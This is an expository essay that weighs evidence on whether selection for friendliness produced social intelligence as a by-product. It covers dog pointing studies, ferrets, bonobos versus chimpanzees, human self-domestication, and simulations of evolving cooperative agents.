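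So selection could act on gesture-reading, and the heritability estimate is close to the 0.40 assumed in the earlier worked example. But the estimate does not show that anyone selected for this skill. Zachary Silver, a psychologist at Yale, told Smithsonian that the study was very strong evidence that following human cues was a key target of selection during domestication. Heritability can't support so strong a claim, because it describes the differences in one population now, and many traits that nobody has bred for are heritable. Strong selection also tends to use up genetic variation, so a trait that people had selected strongly for thousands of years might vary less today.

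It is also unclear what the puppies inherited. *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?* (Cimarelli and Range, 2022) points out that the experimenter kept her finger near the right cup until the puppy chose, so a puppy could succeed by going to the hand. Cimarelli and Range also find it odd that only pointing was highly heritable when the two gesture tasks were so similar. Pointing always came second, when the puppies were getting tired, so the scores may partly reflect how long a puppy can concentrate. In the face-looking task, the talking person was the only interesting thing in the pen, and a talking toy might have held the puppies' attention just as well.

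Axios' *Dogs understand social cues from early age, study finds* (2021) also reports that the puppies' tendency to approach the experimenter was less heritable than their ability to follow a point. Suppose its heritability was 20%. If genes affected point-following only by making puppies readier to approach people, point-following could be no more than 20% heritable. Since its actual heritability was above 40%, more than half of the inherited variation in point-following would have to come from something else. This counts against a simple by-product account, but a short test of approach is a rough measure of friendliness, and random error lowers measured heritability. If half the variation in approach scores was random, the heritability of the underlying trait would be 40%, and the argument would be much weaker.

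### Gesture skills that vary together

*Individual differences in cooperative communicative skills* (MacLean, Herrmann and colleagues, 2017) is the largest study of how dogs' abilities relate to one another. It tested 552 dogs, including assistance dogs, explosive-detection dogs and pets, on 25 tasks over four sessions of about an hour each. It used factor analysis, which finds groups of tasks on which the same individuals tend to do well. Following a point, following a gaze and using a reaching gesture formed one group, memory tasks formed another, and tests of self-control formed a third, so skill at reading gestures did not simply reflect general intelligence.

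MacLean and colleagues next compared 430 of the dogs with 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees on eight similar tasks, four social and four physical. They repeatedly resampled the scores and sorted the tasks into two clusters each time. In dogs and children, any two of the pointing, gaze and reaching tasks were in the same cluster in at least 90% of the resamples, compared with an average of 48% in chimpanzees.

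MacLean and colleagues suggest that dogs and humans evolved this pattern separately, after selection in both lineages for tolerance and low aggression. Their study provides little support for that explanation. Chimpanzees do badly on tasks like these, and animals that guess on two tasks will get unrelated scores, so the cluster may be missing only because the chimpanzees lacked the skill or did not use it. The researchers also note that dogs could have inherited the pattern from wolves, and that checking this would require testing hundreds of wolves.

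The abilities that did not correlate with gesture-reading matter more for the by-product hypothesis than those that did. The dogs that looked most at a person's face when a game stopped, or when a container would not open, were not noticeably better at following gestures. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* cites research linking such looking to sociability and other research linking it to anxiety. If some dogs read people better mainly because they were more interested in them, the dogs that looked more at faces should also have followed gestures better. However, a dog may also look up because it has given up on the container, so this is only indirect evidence about friendliness.

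### The missing genetic correlation

According to Cimarelli and Range, Bray's team estimated heritability for each behaviour separately and did not report whether scores on different tests were correlated. The published results therefore do not include an estimate of the genetic correlation between friendliness and gesture-reading.

To estimate it, researchers need both measurements on large numbers of related dogs, because the effect would be small. Suppose heritability is 0.20 for friendliness and 0.40 for gesture-reading, and the genetic correlation is 0.3, as in the earlier example. Because each parent passes on half its genes, the expected correlation between a parent's friendliness and its puppy's gesture-reading is

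½ × 0.3 × √0.20 × √0.40 ≈ 0.04

Researchers would need about 4,400 parent–puppy pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this. With 400 pairs, they could expect to detect it only if the genetic correlation were close to 1. A full pedigree is more efficient because it also uses siblings and cousins, but a few hundred puppies would still give a very rough estimate.

Organisations that breed working dogs are the most likely source of such data. MacLean and Bray (2019), in *Ontogeny and Heritability of Cognitive and Behavioral Traits*, studied traits linked to success as a military working dog and found that genetic differences explained a substantial part of the variation both early in life and in young adults. Combining similar records from several breeding programmes could bring the numbers closer to what is needed.

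Comparing breeds is a rougher alternative. *Highly Heritable And Functionally Relevant Breed Differences In Dog Behaviour* (2019) analysed the behaviour of more than 14,000 dogs from 101 breeds. Gitanjali Gnanadesikan and colleagues compared cognition across breeds, combining published genetic data with scores from Dognition, a set of games that owners play with their dogs at home. They found that communication was among the more heritable abilities. With both kinds of data, researchers could check whether friendlier breeds also read gestures better. But even a strong correlation might not be due to shared genes. People who bred retrievers, for example, may have selected separately for good nature and responsiveness.

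### Genes linked to sociability

In 2017 vonHoldt and colleagues linked dogs' interest in people to variants in a stretch of DNA. People with Williams-Beuren syndrome, a condition that makes them exceptionally sociable, are missing the human counterpart of this stretch. *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills* treats the link as a sign that sociability may have a shared biological basis in dogs and humans.

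The study's design leaves room for doubt because vonHoldt's team compared a small number of dogs and wolves. Dogs are more sociable than wolves, so a variant that is common in dogs and rare in wolves will tend to correlate with sociability even if it affects something else, such as digestion. Salomons and colleagues had the same problem with temperament. In both cases, the solution is to look for the link within one species, preferably within one breed.

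Even a secure link between the variants and sociability would not show that they affect social skill. But it would allow a good test of the by-product hypothesis. Researchers could give a pointing test to dogs of one breed and compare those that carry the variants with those that do not. If greater sociability also improves gesture-reading, the carriers should do better.

### Friendly and aggressive dogs

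A simpler test is whether aggressive dogs are worse at following cues. In their 2005 reply to Hare and Tomasello, Miklósi and Topál mentioned observations of 160 dogs of various breeds, in which dogs that were aggressive towards a threatening person followed cues as well as friendly dogs did. If this is right, it poses a problem for the emotional reactivity hypothesis, which treats aggression as one of the obstacles that domestication removed.

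This evidence is hard to weigh, partly because the data were unpublished and Miklósi and Topál gave no scores. A dog that growls at someone who threatens it may also be relaxed and attentive with everyone else, so it need not be less friendly in the sense that matters during a pointing test. The foxes that Belyaev's breeders rejected, by contrast, fled from or bit people who were offering them food.

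Researchers could now repeat the comparison with public data. *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes the records of the 704 dogs in the ManyDogs study. Owners could fill in a questionnaire with 28 questions about aggression and 18 about fear, and 495 dogs have complete answers. However, the pointing test measures individual dogs imprecisely. A dog with a 53% chance of being right on each of 16 trials will score between about 40% and 65% two times in three, by luck alone. Most of the differences between dogs' scores could therefore be due to chance, which would hide all but a strong link with temperament. The study also left out dogs that stopped before the end, and some of those may have been the most fearful.

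### Dogs in five countries

Bräuer, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, tested the related idea that dogs with a closer bond to their owners do better on social tasks. They studied at least 30 hunting dogs and their owners in each of five rural communities, in Germany, Mongolia, Madagascar, Peru and Vanuatu. They combined some of the owners' answers to questions about the relationship into a score.

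This score did not predict how well a dog followed a point, but it did predict whether the dog would approach a strange and possibly dangerous object with its owner. A closer bond seems to have made dogs more willing to go along with their owners without making them better at reading a gesture. But the score measures the owner's opinion of the relationship, not the dog's friendliness.

The team also ran a test with the roles reversed, in which only the dog knew which of four places held food and the owner had to work it out from the dog's behaviour.

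| Country | Dogs following their human's point | Owners reading their dog (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 76% | 56% |
| Mongolia | 70% | 48% |
| Peru | 68% | 43% |
| Madagascar | 67% | 65% |
| Vanuatu | 59% | 82% |

Dogs in Germany, Mongolia and Madagascar followed pointing gestures more often than expected by chance. Dogs in Peru and Vanuatu did not reliably do so, though only eight Peruvian dogs had valid trials. Bräuer and colleagues stress the similarity between countries because the differences in pointing scores were not statistically significant. With samples this small, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the dogs are equally skilled. The measured gap between Germany and Vanuatu is 17 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so the true gap could be negligible or very large.

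The results suggest that dogs can follow pointing without formal training. German hunting dogs have to pass exams, and dogs in Mongolia generally get much less training, yet both groups succeeded.

The owners' scores show how social skill can improve without any change in temperament or genes. Hunters in Vanuatu depend on their dogs' signals to find wild pigs in dense forest, and Bräuer and colleagues think this is why the hunters read their dogs so well. Dogs that depend on people for food have a similar reason to learn what people's movements mean.

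### Free-ranging dogs

Most dogs in the world do not live as Western pets, and many have no owner. Free-ranging dogs in India can follow human pointing, including the complex cues tested in *Free-Ranging Dogs Are Capable of Utilizing Complex Human Pointing Cues*, so the skill probably does not depend on living in a home. No breeder selects these dogs for work with people, so recent selection of that kind does not seem necessary either.

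Free-ranging dogs' response to human pointing changes with age. *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity* describes a test with a simple pointing gesture made close to the food. Pups followed the gesture most often, while juveniles mostly failed to. Adults were more likely to follow it if doing so had just brought them food.

The pups were also less inclined to avoid people, even people who had misled them. This fits unmasking, because the least wary age group followed the gesture most. It also fits the idea that dogs start out ready to follow people and later learn whom to trust, which is useful for dogs living on the street. Because the difference is between age groups, it does not show that a bold juvenile follows pointing better than a shy one.

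### What later breeding added

Breed comparisons suggest that selection for work with people has since improved gesture-reading in some dogs. McCartney and Leavens (2024), in *The Role of Life History and Familiarity*, gave a pointing test to 19 trained working dogs, 19 untrained pets from working breeds, and 16 pets that were toy breeds or mixes. Both working-breed groups did better than the third. Since the pets from working breeds were untrained, breeding probably contributed to the difference, although the groups were small and mixed.

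The kind of work a breed was developed for also matters. McCartney and Leavens describe an experiment by Udell's team in which Border Collies, which herd sheep under a shepherd's direction, and Airedale Terriers followed a brief, distant pointing gesture. Anatolian Shepherds, which guard livestock, did so only after training. In *You talkin' to me?*, a study of how dogs learn by watching people, Dobos and Pongrácz (2024) cite their earlier finding that breeds developed for close cooperation learn more from a human demonstrator than breeds developed for independent work.

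A shepherd who breeds from the dogs that respond best to signals is selecting directly for skill at reading people. These results therefore fit the optional second step in Hare and Tomasello's hypothesis, in which selection improves a skill that first appeared as a by-product. They fit less well with the idea that friendliness is enough. People bred many toy dogs for company, so if that idea were right, toy dogs should respond to signals as well as collies do.

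Breeding may also have changed how well dogs read gestures in ways unrelated to temperament. *Effects of selection for cooperation and attention in dogs* (Gácsi, McGreevy and colleagues, 2009) argues that selection for working in sight of people and selection for focused attention each made dogs better at using human cues. It connects focused attention with short skulls, because short-faced dogs' eyes seem better suited to concentrating on what is straight ahead. Breeders who wanted flat faces may therefore have unintentionally produced dogs that read gestures better. This effect cannot outweigh all others, since at least six of the 16 dogs in McCartney and Leavens's weakest group were pugs, Shih Tzus or their crosses.

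## Ferrets, apes and humans

Dogs, wolves and foxes all belong to the dog family, so a link between friendliness and social skill in these animals might be specific to that family. If the link is general, it should also appear in other domesticated animals and in wild species that have evolved to be less aggressive.

### Ferrets and their wild relatives

People have probably been breeding ferrets from European polecats for more than two thousand years, at first for hunting. Hernádi, Kis and colleagues (2012), in *Man's Underground Best Friend*, compared 17 pet ferrets with 18 small dogs and 16 hand-reared "wild hybrids". The hybrids ranged from purely wild to one-sixteenth wild, and only half were related to the European polecat. The rest came from steppe polecats, European mink or a Siberian weasel, so the group is an imperfect stand-in for the ferret's ancestor.

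In one test, a person held the animal at face height for 30 seconds and tried to keep eye contact. Ferrets and dogs looked at their owner's eyes longer than at a stranger's, but the hybrids did not. In another, the owner and a stranger both held out food and called. Ferrets and dogs usually went to their owner, while the hybrids showed a slight preference for the stranger.

The animals also did an object choice task. The experimenter either kept touching one of two containers until the animal chose, or pointed briefly and took her hand away. Both containers held food, so the animals could not use smell to choose. Ferrets followed both cues more often than chance and about as well as the dogs, and they succeeded from the first trial. The hybrids chose the indicated container in little more than half of the trials.

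Contact with people does not explain the difference. The ferrets lived in outdoor enclosures and saw people daily, while 10 of the 16 hybrids lived in their owners' flats. Attraction to hands could explain success when the experimenter was still touching the container, but it explains success with the brief point less well, because she had withdrawn her hand before the animal could move.

Fewer hybrids than ferrets were willing to take part, and the hybrids that completed all 12 trials had more ferret ancestry than those that did not. This comparison resembles the crossing experiment that could be done with the Novosibirsk foxes. The results suggest that ferrets inherit a willingness to work with people, but do not show that they inherit social skill along with it.

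Hernádi and colleagues conclude that domestication changed ferrets genetically in ways that improved their social skills with humans. Their experiment can't show which trait people selected for. But ferrets hunt inside burrows, where they can't see anyone pointing, so hunters had little reason to breed them for following gestures and good reason to breed them for coming back and tolerating handling. Direct selection for gesture-reading therefore seems less plausible in ferrets than in dogs.

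Unmasking is also less plausible in ferrets than in dogs, because polecats live mostly alone. Wolves have packmates to watch, and a calm wolf could apply that skill to people. Young polecats follow their mothers, and adults deal with rivals and mates, but it is unclear whether polecats use each other's movements to find food. If they don't, ferrets may instead have become readier to learn about people when young.

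### Other animals that follow human cues

The evidence from other domestic animals is less complete. Hernádi and colleagues cite studies in which cats, horses and goats found hidden food by following a pointing gesture, and Lea and Osthaus add pigs to the list. But a domestic goat's success does not show that domestication helped, because a wild goat raised on the same farm might do just as well.

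Some undomesticated animals can also follow pointing, including elephants, seals, sea lions and dolphins, although many of the marine mammals had been trained. Domestication is therefore not necessary for the skill.

Domestication is not sufficient either. Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. Phylogeny in Primate/Canid Comparisons*, cite several studies in which dogs from shelters or kennels did poorly. One of these studies tested golden and Labrador retrievers, the same breeds as the assistance-dog puppies that followed a nearby point without training. Dogs may need experience of people to follow the harder gestures, though kennel dogs may also be more nervous than pets.

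According to the by-product hypothesis, selecting for friendliness makes animals better at reading others than their ancestors would have been with the same upbringing. Domestication need not be necessary or sufficient for this skill, so an elephant's success is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. If unmasking is right, some wild animals should also follow human cues once they are at ease with people. The informative comparison is between a domestic animal and a wild relative with similar experience, so the ferret study is more useful than a longer list of species that follow human cues.

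### Do dogs outperform chimpanzees?

Dogs became famous for following gestures partly because chimpanzees, our close relatives, seemed bad at it. Hare and others took this as a sign that domestication had given dogs a skill resembling that of human infants. Clark and colleagues checked whether researchers had tested dogs and primates in the same way. They collected 71 studies covering 2,064 dogs and 470 apes and monkeys, most of them chimpanzees, and found large differences in how the animals were raised and tested.

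| | Dogs | Apes and monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Close daily contact with people | 91% | 6% |
| Barrier between animal and experimenter | Under 1% | 99% |
| Fingertip at least 40 cm from the container | 74% | 16% |
| Point made in view and held until the animal chose | 42% | 90% |
| Point made across the body | 18% | 74% |
| Median distance between containers | 155 cm | 58 cm |

Some of these differences favour the apes and monkeys. They usually saw a hand that stayed close to the container until they chose, which ought to be easier to follow than a brief gesture from further away. But they had much less experience of people than dogs do, and nearly all of them were tested through a cage.

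As in the earlier experiment on dogs in ape-like conditions, barriers seem to affect dogs' willingness to choose more than their accuracy. Clark and Leavens (2021), in *The performance of domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris)*, tested 24 pet dogs, half of them inside a child's playpen. The median dog in a playpen chose correctly on 88% of trials when the cups were 60 cm apart, but on 50% when they were 2.5 metres apart. The figure fell because the dogs more often made no choice, while wrong choices were not significantly more common. Dogs outside the playpen had a median of 75% at both distances.

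Clark and Leavens describe an experiment by Mulcahy and Call in which three species of great ape scored 17 percentage points higher when the containers were 2.5 metres apart than when they were 60 cm apart. Mulcahy and his colleagues suggest that an ape with food in front of it watches the food instead of the person. A wrong guess also wastes more effort when the ape has to walk to the container.

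Upbringing also matters, since apes raised in close contact with people follow pointing better than apes raised in institutions. In a comparison that matched the apes for age, sex and species, those raised among people scored about as well as two-and-a-half-year-old children had in earlier studies.

Clark and colleagues claim that the difference between dogs and primates disappears once animals are matched for experience and procedure. Their data are poorly suited to testing this, because for several gestures every animal in the high-contact group was a dog. Some of their results also conflict. Among primates tested with only one kind of point, those that saw a nearby point did better, but primates tested with several kinds did better with distant ones. The review shows that existing studies cannot establish that dogs are better than chimpanzees, but it does not show that the two are equally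 good.

Finding that dogs are no better than chimpanzees would only slightly weaken the by-product hypothesis, because the two species differ in so many ways that a gap between them would be weak evidence about the effect of friendliness. Chimpanzees and bonobos are a much closer comparison.

### Self-domestication in bonobos

Bonobos and chimpanzees shared an ancestor within about the last two million years, and they look much alike. Chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups and sometimes of their own. Bonobos are less violent, and groups that meet may mingle and share food. Hare, Wobber and Wrangham (2012), in *The self-domestication hypothesis*, proposed that natural selection had favoured less aggressive bonobos, much as breeders favour less aggressive domestic animals, with similar side effects.

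The proposed cause is bonobos' food supply, which is larger and steadier than that of most chimpanzees, so females can travel together all year instead of spreading out to feed. Females that stay together can join forces against an aggressive male and choose calmer males as mates. Over many generations, calmer males would have left more offspring. Hare attributes bonobos' smaller skulls, pale lips and adult playfulness to the same process. *The founder sociality hypothesis* (2021) gives another explanation for their tolerance, tracing it partly to the bonobo ancestors that first crossed the Congo River.

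If bonobos, the friendlier ape, became more socially skilled as a by-product of selection for friendliness, they should do better than chimpanzees on social tasks but not on physical ones. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) gave 16 tasks to 34 bonobos and 106 chimpanzees. All were orphans raised by people in African sanctuaries, so the two species had more similar backgrounds than most dogs and wolves in such comparisons.

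Bonobos scored about 53% on the tasks the team grouped as "theory of mind", and chimpanzees about 40%. Chimpanzees did better on tasks involving tools and physical causes, scoring about 65% against the bonobos' 51%. Both differences remained when the team compared the bonobos with 34 chimpanzees of similar age and sex. But the theory of mind group contained only two tasks, following a person's gaze and recognising what she was trying to do, and neither required an ape to work out what someone believed.

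Part of the bonobos' advantage may come from watching people's eyes, since an ape that does so will more often notice when the eyes move. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* (2015) reports that bonobos make more eye contact than chimpanzees, and raises the possibility that the test results reflect differences in attention and motivation rather than ability.

Bonobos were no better than chimpanzees at communication, which included using a person's cues to find hidden food. Hare accepts that the two species do not differ in their use of human gestures. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because gesture-reading is the skill that improved in the tame foxes. A supporter could reasonably answer that bonobos became friendlier towards each other, not towards humans, and that apes raised by people already have little fear of them. But then we can learn little from tests with human partners,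 and researchers would need to compare how well each species reads its own kind.

Chimpanzees also show that a fairly intolerant animal can be good at reading others. They keep track of what a rival can see and has seen, and use this to get food. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked where a person would wrongly expect to find an object, which suggests some grasp of false beliefs. According to *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (2017), bonobos appear to have comparable abilities, and most of the positive results for chimpanzees come from contests over food. If friendliness matters here, it probably affects whether apes use their understanding of others to cooperate, rather than whether they have that understanding.

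### Tolerance and cooperation

Hare and colleagues tested this idea in 2007 with a task that two apes must solve together. A board carrying food lies out of reach, with a loose rope threaded through it. If one ape pulls alone, the rope slides out, so the apes have to pull both ends at once. Bonobos shared food more readily than chimpanzees when the experimenters offered it without the task. They also cooperated more than chimpanzees when the food sat in a single pile that one ape could take. The researchers concluded that tolerance had made the cooperation possible.

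Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, repeated the main parts of the experiment at Leipzig Zoo. They again found that bonobos cooperated more over food in a single pile. But the two species were about equally willing to feed side by side, so a general difference in tolerance could not explain the result. The cooperation test involved only one group of each species, with seven bonobos and 11 chimpanzees. As with the single line of tame foxes, the one group of bonobos may be unusual for reasons unrelated to its species.

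Other direct comparisons of bonobos and chimpanzees have produced conflicting results. Nolte and colleagues count four studies in which bonobos were more cooperative or generous, three in which neither species helped, and four in which chimpanzees were more tolerant or generous. Most of those favouring chimpanzees tested whole groups instead of pairs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Much of the apparent difference in tolerance between bonobos and chimpanzees may come from differences between groups. *Drivers of Dyadic Cofeeding Tolerance in Pan* (2022) reports no consistent difference between the species in how readily pairs feed together, and cites earlier findings that tolerance varies more within each species than between them. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees* (2023) also argues against treating one species as tolerant and the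 other as not. However, zoos give both species a steady food supply, which may hide a difference in tolerance that exists in the wild, where the two species still differ in lethal violence.

Variation within a species could be more useful than the contrast between species. When researchers pair chimpanzees that tolerate each other well, the pairs cooperate more like bonobos. No selection takes place between pairings, so this is good evidence that tolerance can let chimpanzees use an ability to cooperate that they already have. It does not show that tolerance makes an ape better at working out what its partner wants.

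### Self-domestication in humans

Hare proposes that natural selection in humans favoured those who were friendly within their group, and that greater tolerance let them use existing social skills with more partners. Ideas could then spread and accumulate, which might explain why complex tools and art became common long after human brains had reached roughly their modern size. He thinks that humans, unlike other domestic animals, also needed a large increase in self-control.

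The fossil evidence is indirect. Human brow ridges shrank and faces became shorter, and Hare links both changes to lower testosterone and so to less aggression. Every step in this inference is uncertain, and neither brow ridges nor face length measures social skill. Changes in diet, climate or mate choice could also have altered the face.

In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) argues that selection in humans reduced only reactive aggression, which is an impulsive response to a threat or frustration, and not proactive aggression, which is planned. Humans fight within their groups hundreds of times less often than chimpanzees or bonobos do, yet they also plan wars and murders. Wrangham argues that this selection began more than 300,000 years ago.

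Wrangham reviews nine explanations and asks how each would have stopped the strongest fighters from having the most children. He thinks most of them fail. One is that women preferred gentle men, but male chimpanzees and baboons can force females to mate, and early human males might have done the same. He argues instead that weaker men used language to conspire against bullies and kill them. Hunter-gatherer societies have killed would-be despots in this way.

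In Wrangham's explanation, conspirators planning a killing had to sound each other out, judge who would keep the secret and trust one another to act. If he is right, people needed considerable social intelligence before selection could make them less aggressive, so friendliness could not have produced that intelligence.

In *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, Thomas and Kirby (2018) argue instead that self-domestication helped to make people sensitive to whether someone is trying to communicate, and that language depended on this sensitivity. Part of their evidence comes from the Bengalese finch, which people have bred for white plumage for about 250 years. The finch's song now depends much more on learning, although nobody selected for it. Communication therefore changed as a by-product of selection, but the breeders were choosing colour, not friendliness, and learning a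 song is different from understanding another bird.

Both accounts could be partly right. A little language may have made conspiracy possible, and calmer groups may then have developed more language. Such feedback would make it nearly impossible to tell from fossils which came first.

### Self-control and shared care

Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, doubt that humans resemble domestic animals closely enough for the comparison to help. About 80% of domesticated species have smaller brains than their ancestors, but human brains grew through most of our evolution and shrank by about 10% only in the last 10,000 years. Early humans also hunted together and helped raise each other's children. In this they were more like wolves than like dogs, which live largely on what people provide.

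Genetic evidence for the comparison is thin as well. Shilton and colleagues describe a study that listed 742 genes favoured by recent selection in humans and 691 in dogs, cats, horses or cattle. The lists shared 41 genes. Two random lists of these lengths, drawn from about 20,000 genes, would share about 26, so the overlap is larger than expected by chance but not by much.

Shilton and colleagues propose that selection favoured emotional control instead. A person with good emotional control can stay calm while learning to make a stone tool, follow the group's rules, and become violent when the group expects it. Emotional control therefore explains human cruelty better than a general loss of aggression does. They add that if selection against reactive aggression is enough to count as self-domestication, meerkats and mole rats should count as self-domesticated too.

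Hare also considers self-control essential, so the disagreement with him is smaller than it sounds. The two accounts differ mainly in what they predict about other species. If self-control is the important trait, an animal that is friendly but impulsive should gain little social skill. Wrangham objects that self-control does not explain what stopped violent men. A man capable of self-control might still have done better by bullying others.

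The primatologists Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik argue that our ancestors came to depend on helpers to raise their infants, which favoured people who were attentive to others and willing to share. They think this new motivation, combined with the intelligence that apes already had, led to human forms of cooperation and teaching. Their argument resembles the by-product hypothesis because a social motive gives old abilities a new use, but the motive comes from childcare rather than from selection against aggression.

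Wolves offer some support for this view, since they share the care of pups more than dogs do and also cooperate better with each other. But wolves also hunt together, so shared care need not be the reason they cooperate better. Wrangham objects that other human species probably shared childcare too. If so, shared care cannot explain traits found only in our species.

### Shy children and Williams syndrome

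In humans, low aggression and eagerness for company do not always go together. Hare cites studies by Henry Wellman and colleagues, who observed young children's temperaments and later tested whether they understood that others can hold false beliefs. The children who understood this earliest were unaggressive but also socially reserved. A reserved child may spend more time watching others. Similarly, Herrmann and colleagues had expected bonobos to do well partly because they are more cautious than chimpanzees. The findings in children support a link between social understanding and low aggression, but not between social understanding and eagerness for company.

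People with Williams syndrome show that eagerness to an unusual degree. They are missing one copy of nearly 30 genes on chromosome 7. In *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution*, Niego and Benítez-Burraco (2019) call the condition "hyper-domesticated", citing small jaws and teeth, a smaller brain and a weak response to fearful faces by the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear.

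Friendliness does not always improve social understanding. People with Williams syndrome are unusually friendly, but their ability to read others is uneven. They recognise unfamiliar faces normally, yet have trouble telling when someone is upset. Niego and Benítez-Burraco describe an experiment in which they were very good at following a person's gaze to the right object, but did worse on the tasks that followed because they kept looking at the person's face. Their strong interest in people helped with one part of social understanding and interfered with another.

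So friendliness and social skill do not always occur together. This is compatible with unmasking, because most people are already calm and interested enough to learn from those around them. The syndrome is a greater problem for the idea that the same genes increase both traits.

Williams syndrome is a poor model of selection for friendliness because the missing genes affect much more than sociability. People with the syndrome have intellectual disabilities and severe difficulty with spatial tasks, so they may fail a social test because they cannot follow the instructions or remember the story. Researchers can allow for some of this by comparing them with people who have other conditions and similar general abilities, but they cannot tell what the same increase in sociability would have done in an otherwise typical brain.

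Selection, unlike a deletion, usually changes many genes slightly over many generations, and it tends to remove combinations that harm survival or reproduction. A deletion removes a copy of many genes at once, and no later generations have adjusted to the loss. People with an extra copy of the same region can have severe speech problems and defiant behaviour, so too many copies can be harmful as well as too few. As with dogs, a fairer test would be whether common gene variants that make people slightly more or less sociable also affect how well they understand others.

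## Cooperation and intelligence in simulated populations

Nobody knows what the first dog keepers selected for, and even Belyaev's breeders may have selected for an attraction to human hands along with tameness. In a computer simulation, researchers write the rules that determine which individuals reproduce, so they can tell a target of selection from a by-product. They can also rerun the simulation with new founders to see whether a change was due to genetic drift.

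Simulated agents have only the abilities and genes their designer allows. If one gene controls both temperament and social skill, for example, the two will evolve together because the designer linked them. A simulation can therefore show that social intelligence could evolve in a particular way, but not that it did so in foxes or humans.

### Networks that pay for their neurons

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) tested whether living among potential cooperators can favour intelligence. Each of their 50 agents had a small artificial neural network that took the agent's own payoff and its partner's payoff from the last round of a game and gave the probability that the agent would cooperate in the next. Between its inputs and output, the network could have up to ten units for computing and ten for memory. The researchers measured intelligence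 by the number of these units.

Every agent played repeated rounds against every other. In some runs the game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 6 points each and two defectors get 2, but when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. In others it was the snowdrift game, in which cooperating with a defector earns more points than defecting against one. An agent's fitness was its average points per round minus a penalty that grew with its number of neurons. Fitter agents left more offspring, and mutations could add or remove neurons. The team ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations each time.

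An agent with no neurons incurred no penalty but could only repeat its first move. Unconditional cooperation, the closest thing to friendliness in this model, therefore needed no intelligence, and neither did unconditional defection. A larger network could spread only if the gain from its decisions exceeded the penalty for its neurons.

Larger networks evolved. Some forgave a single defection but retaliated after two, some gave up on partners that nearly always defected, and some cooperated at first and then began to cheat. Selection for more neurons was strongest while cooperation was spreading from a low level. Once cooperation was common, agents that always cooperated could do well without the fitness penalty of extra neurons. Their success then allowed defectors to spread again, so the populations cycled between cooperation and defection.

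The simulations also showed signs of the ratchet that Humphrey described. When most moves in the prisoner's dilemma were cooperative, selection for neurons grew stronger as strategies resembling tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, became more common.

Fitness in this model was game payoff, not friendliness. Larger networks spread because they earned more points, so selection acted directly on intelligence, as the social intelligence hypothesis proposes. Intelligence also did not reliably make the populations friendlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated somewhat less on average, and in the snowdrift game the relationship was close to zero. Neuron count indicates how complex an agent's behaviour could be, but it doesn't measure how well the agent reads its partner.

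### When cooperation makes thinking unnecessary

McNally and colleagues suggest that high relatedness may hinder the evolution of intelligence. Relatives can gain from cooperating unconditionally, which requires no neurons.

*Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* describes a similar effect. Its agents play both one-off and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. An agent can follow the same habit in both, or give up some of its payoff to find out which kind of game it is in and choose accordingly. When the structure of the population affects who meets whom, selection favours habitual cooperation and acts against deliberation. The agents deliberate about the game and not about their partner's mind, so this is only indirect evidence about social intelligence. But it suggests that selection for friendliness could weaken selection for social intelligence,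 because an agent gains less from judging its partners carefully if they are all dependable.

According to *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, agents that cooperate only with cooperators give others an incentive to hide their defections. Better deception could then favour better detection, although the paper's model did not include this arms race.

Other models reward social skill directly. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) uses the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns to claim the larger share of a growing pot or leave it for the other. Agents that reasoned a limited number of steps ahead about their partner did well under natural selection, provided they sometimes made mistakes. In the model from *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, the ability to work together was more likely to evolve first through conflict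 between groups, and only later for tasks such as getting food. Hostility towards outsiders can therefore favour social skill too.

A cooperative nature might also evolve first and create conditions that favor intelligence. *Collaboration leads to cooperation on sparse networks* describes this conjecture about human evolution and cites dos Santos and West for a formal model of it. Selection would still act directly on intelligence once people had become cooperative. This matches the optional second step in Hare and Tomasello's hypothesis rather than the first, in which social intelligence arises as a by-product.

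### Agents that infer what others value

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, started from the other end and asked how theory of mind helps cooperation. They designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which values another agent's payoff to the extent that it believes the other is a reciprocator too. Agent i tries to maximise

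U_i = R_i + Σ B_ij × R_j

where R_i is its own payoff, R_j is the payoff of another agent j, and B_ij is its belief, from 0 to 1, that j is a reciprocator. The sum covers all the other agents.

A reciprocator values another agent's payoff in proportion to how sure it is that the agent is also a reciprocator. It cannot see what others value, so it infers this from their choices. Suppose Alice can give up 1 point so that Bob gets 3. Bob is a reciprocator, and he starts out 50% sure that Alice is one too, 25% sure that she is selfish, and 25% sure that she is an altruist, who values everyone's payoff as much as her own. An altruist would give, and so would a reciprocator who was 50% sure of Bob, since half of 3 is more than 1. Alice keeps her point. If agents do the opposite of what they intend one time in 40, Bob should now be 93% sure that she is selfish and only 5% sure that she is a reciprocator.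 When his turn comes, giving her 3 points is worth about 0.14 to him, less than the 1 point he would give up, so he keeps his point too.

Bob also has to consider what Alice believes about him. If he had refused her first, he could not conclude from her refusal that she was selfish, because a reciprocator would also have had good reason to refuse him. Simple strategies such as tit-for-tat respond to a refusal regardless of the reason for it.

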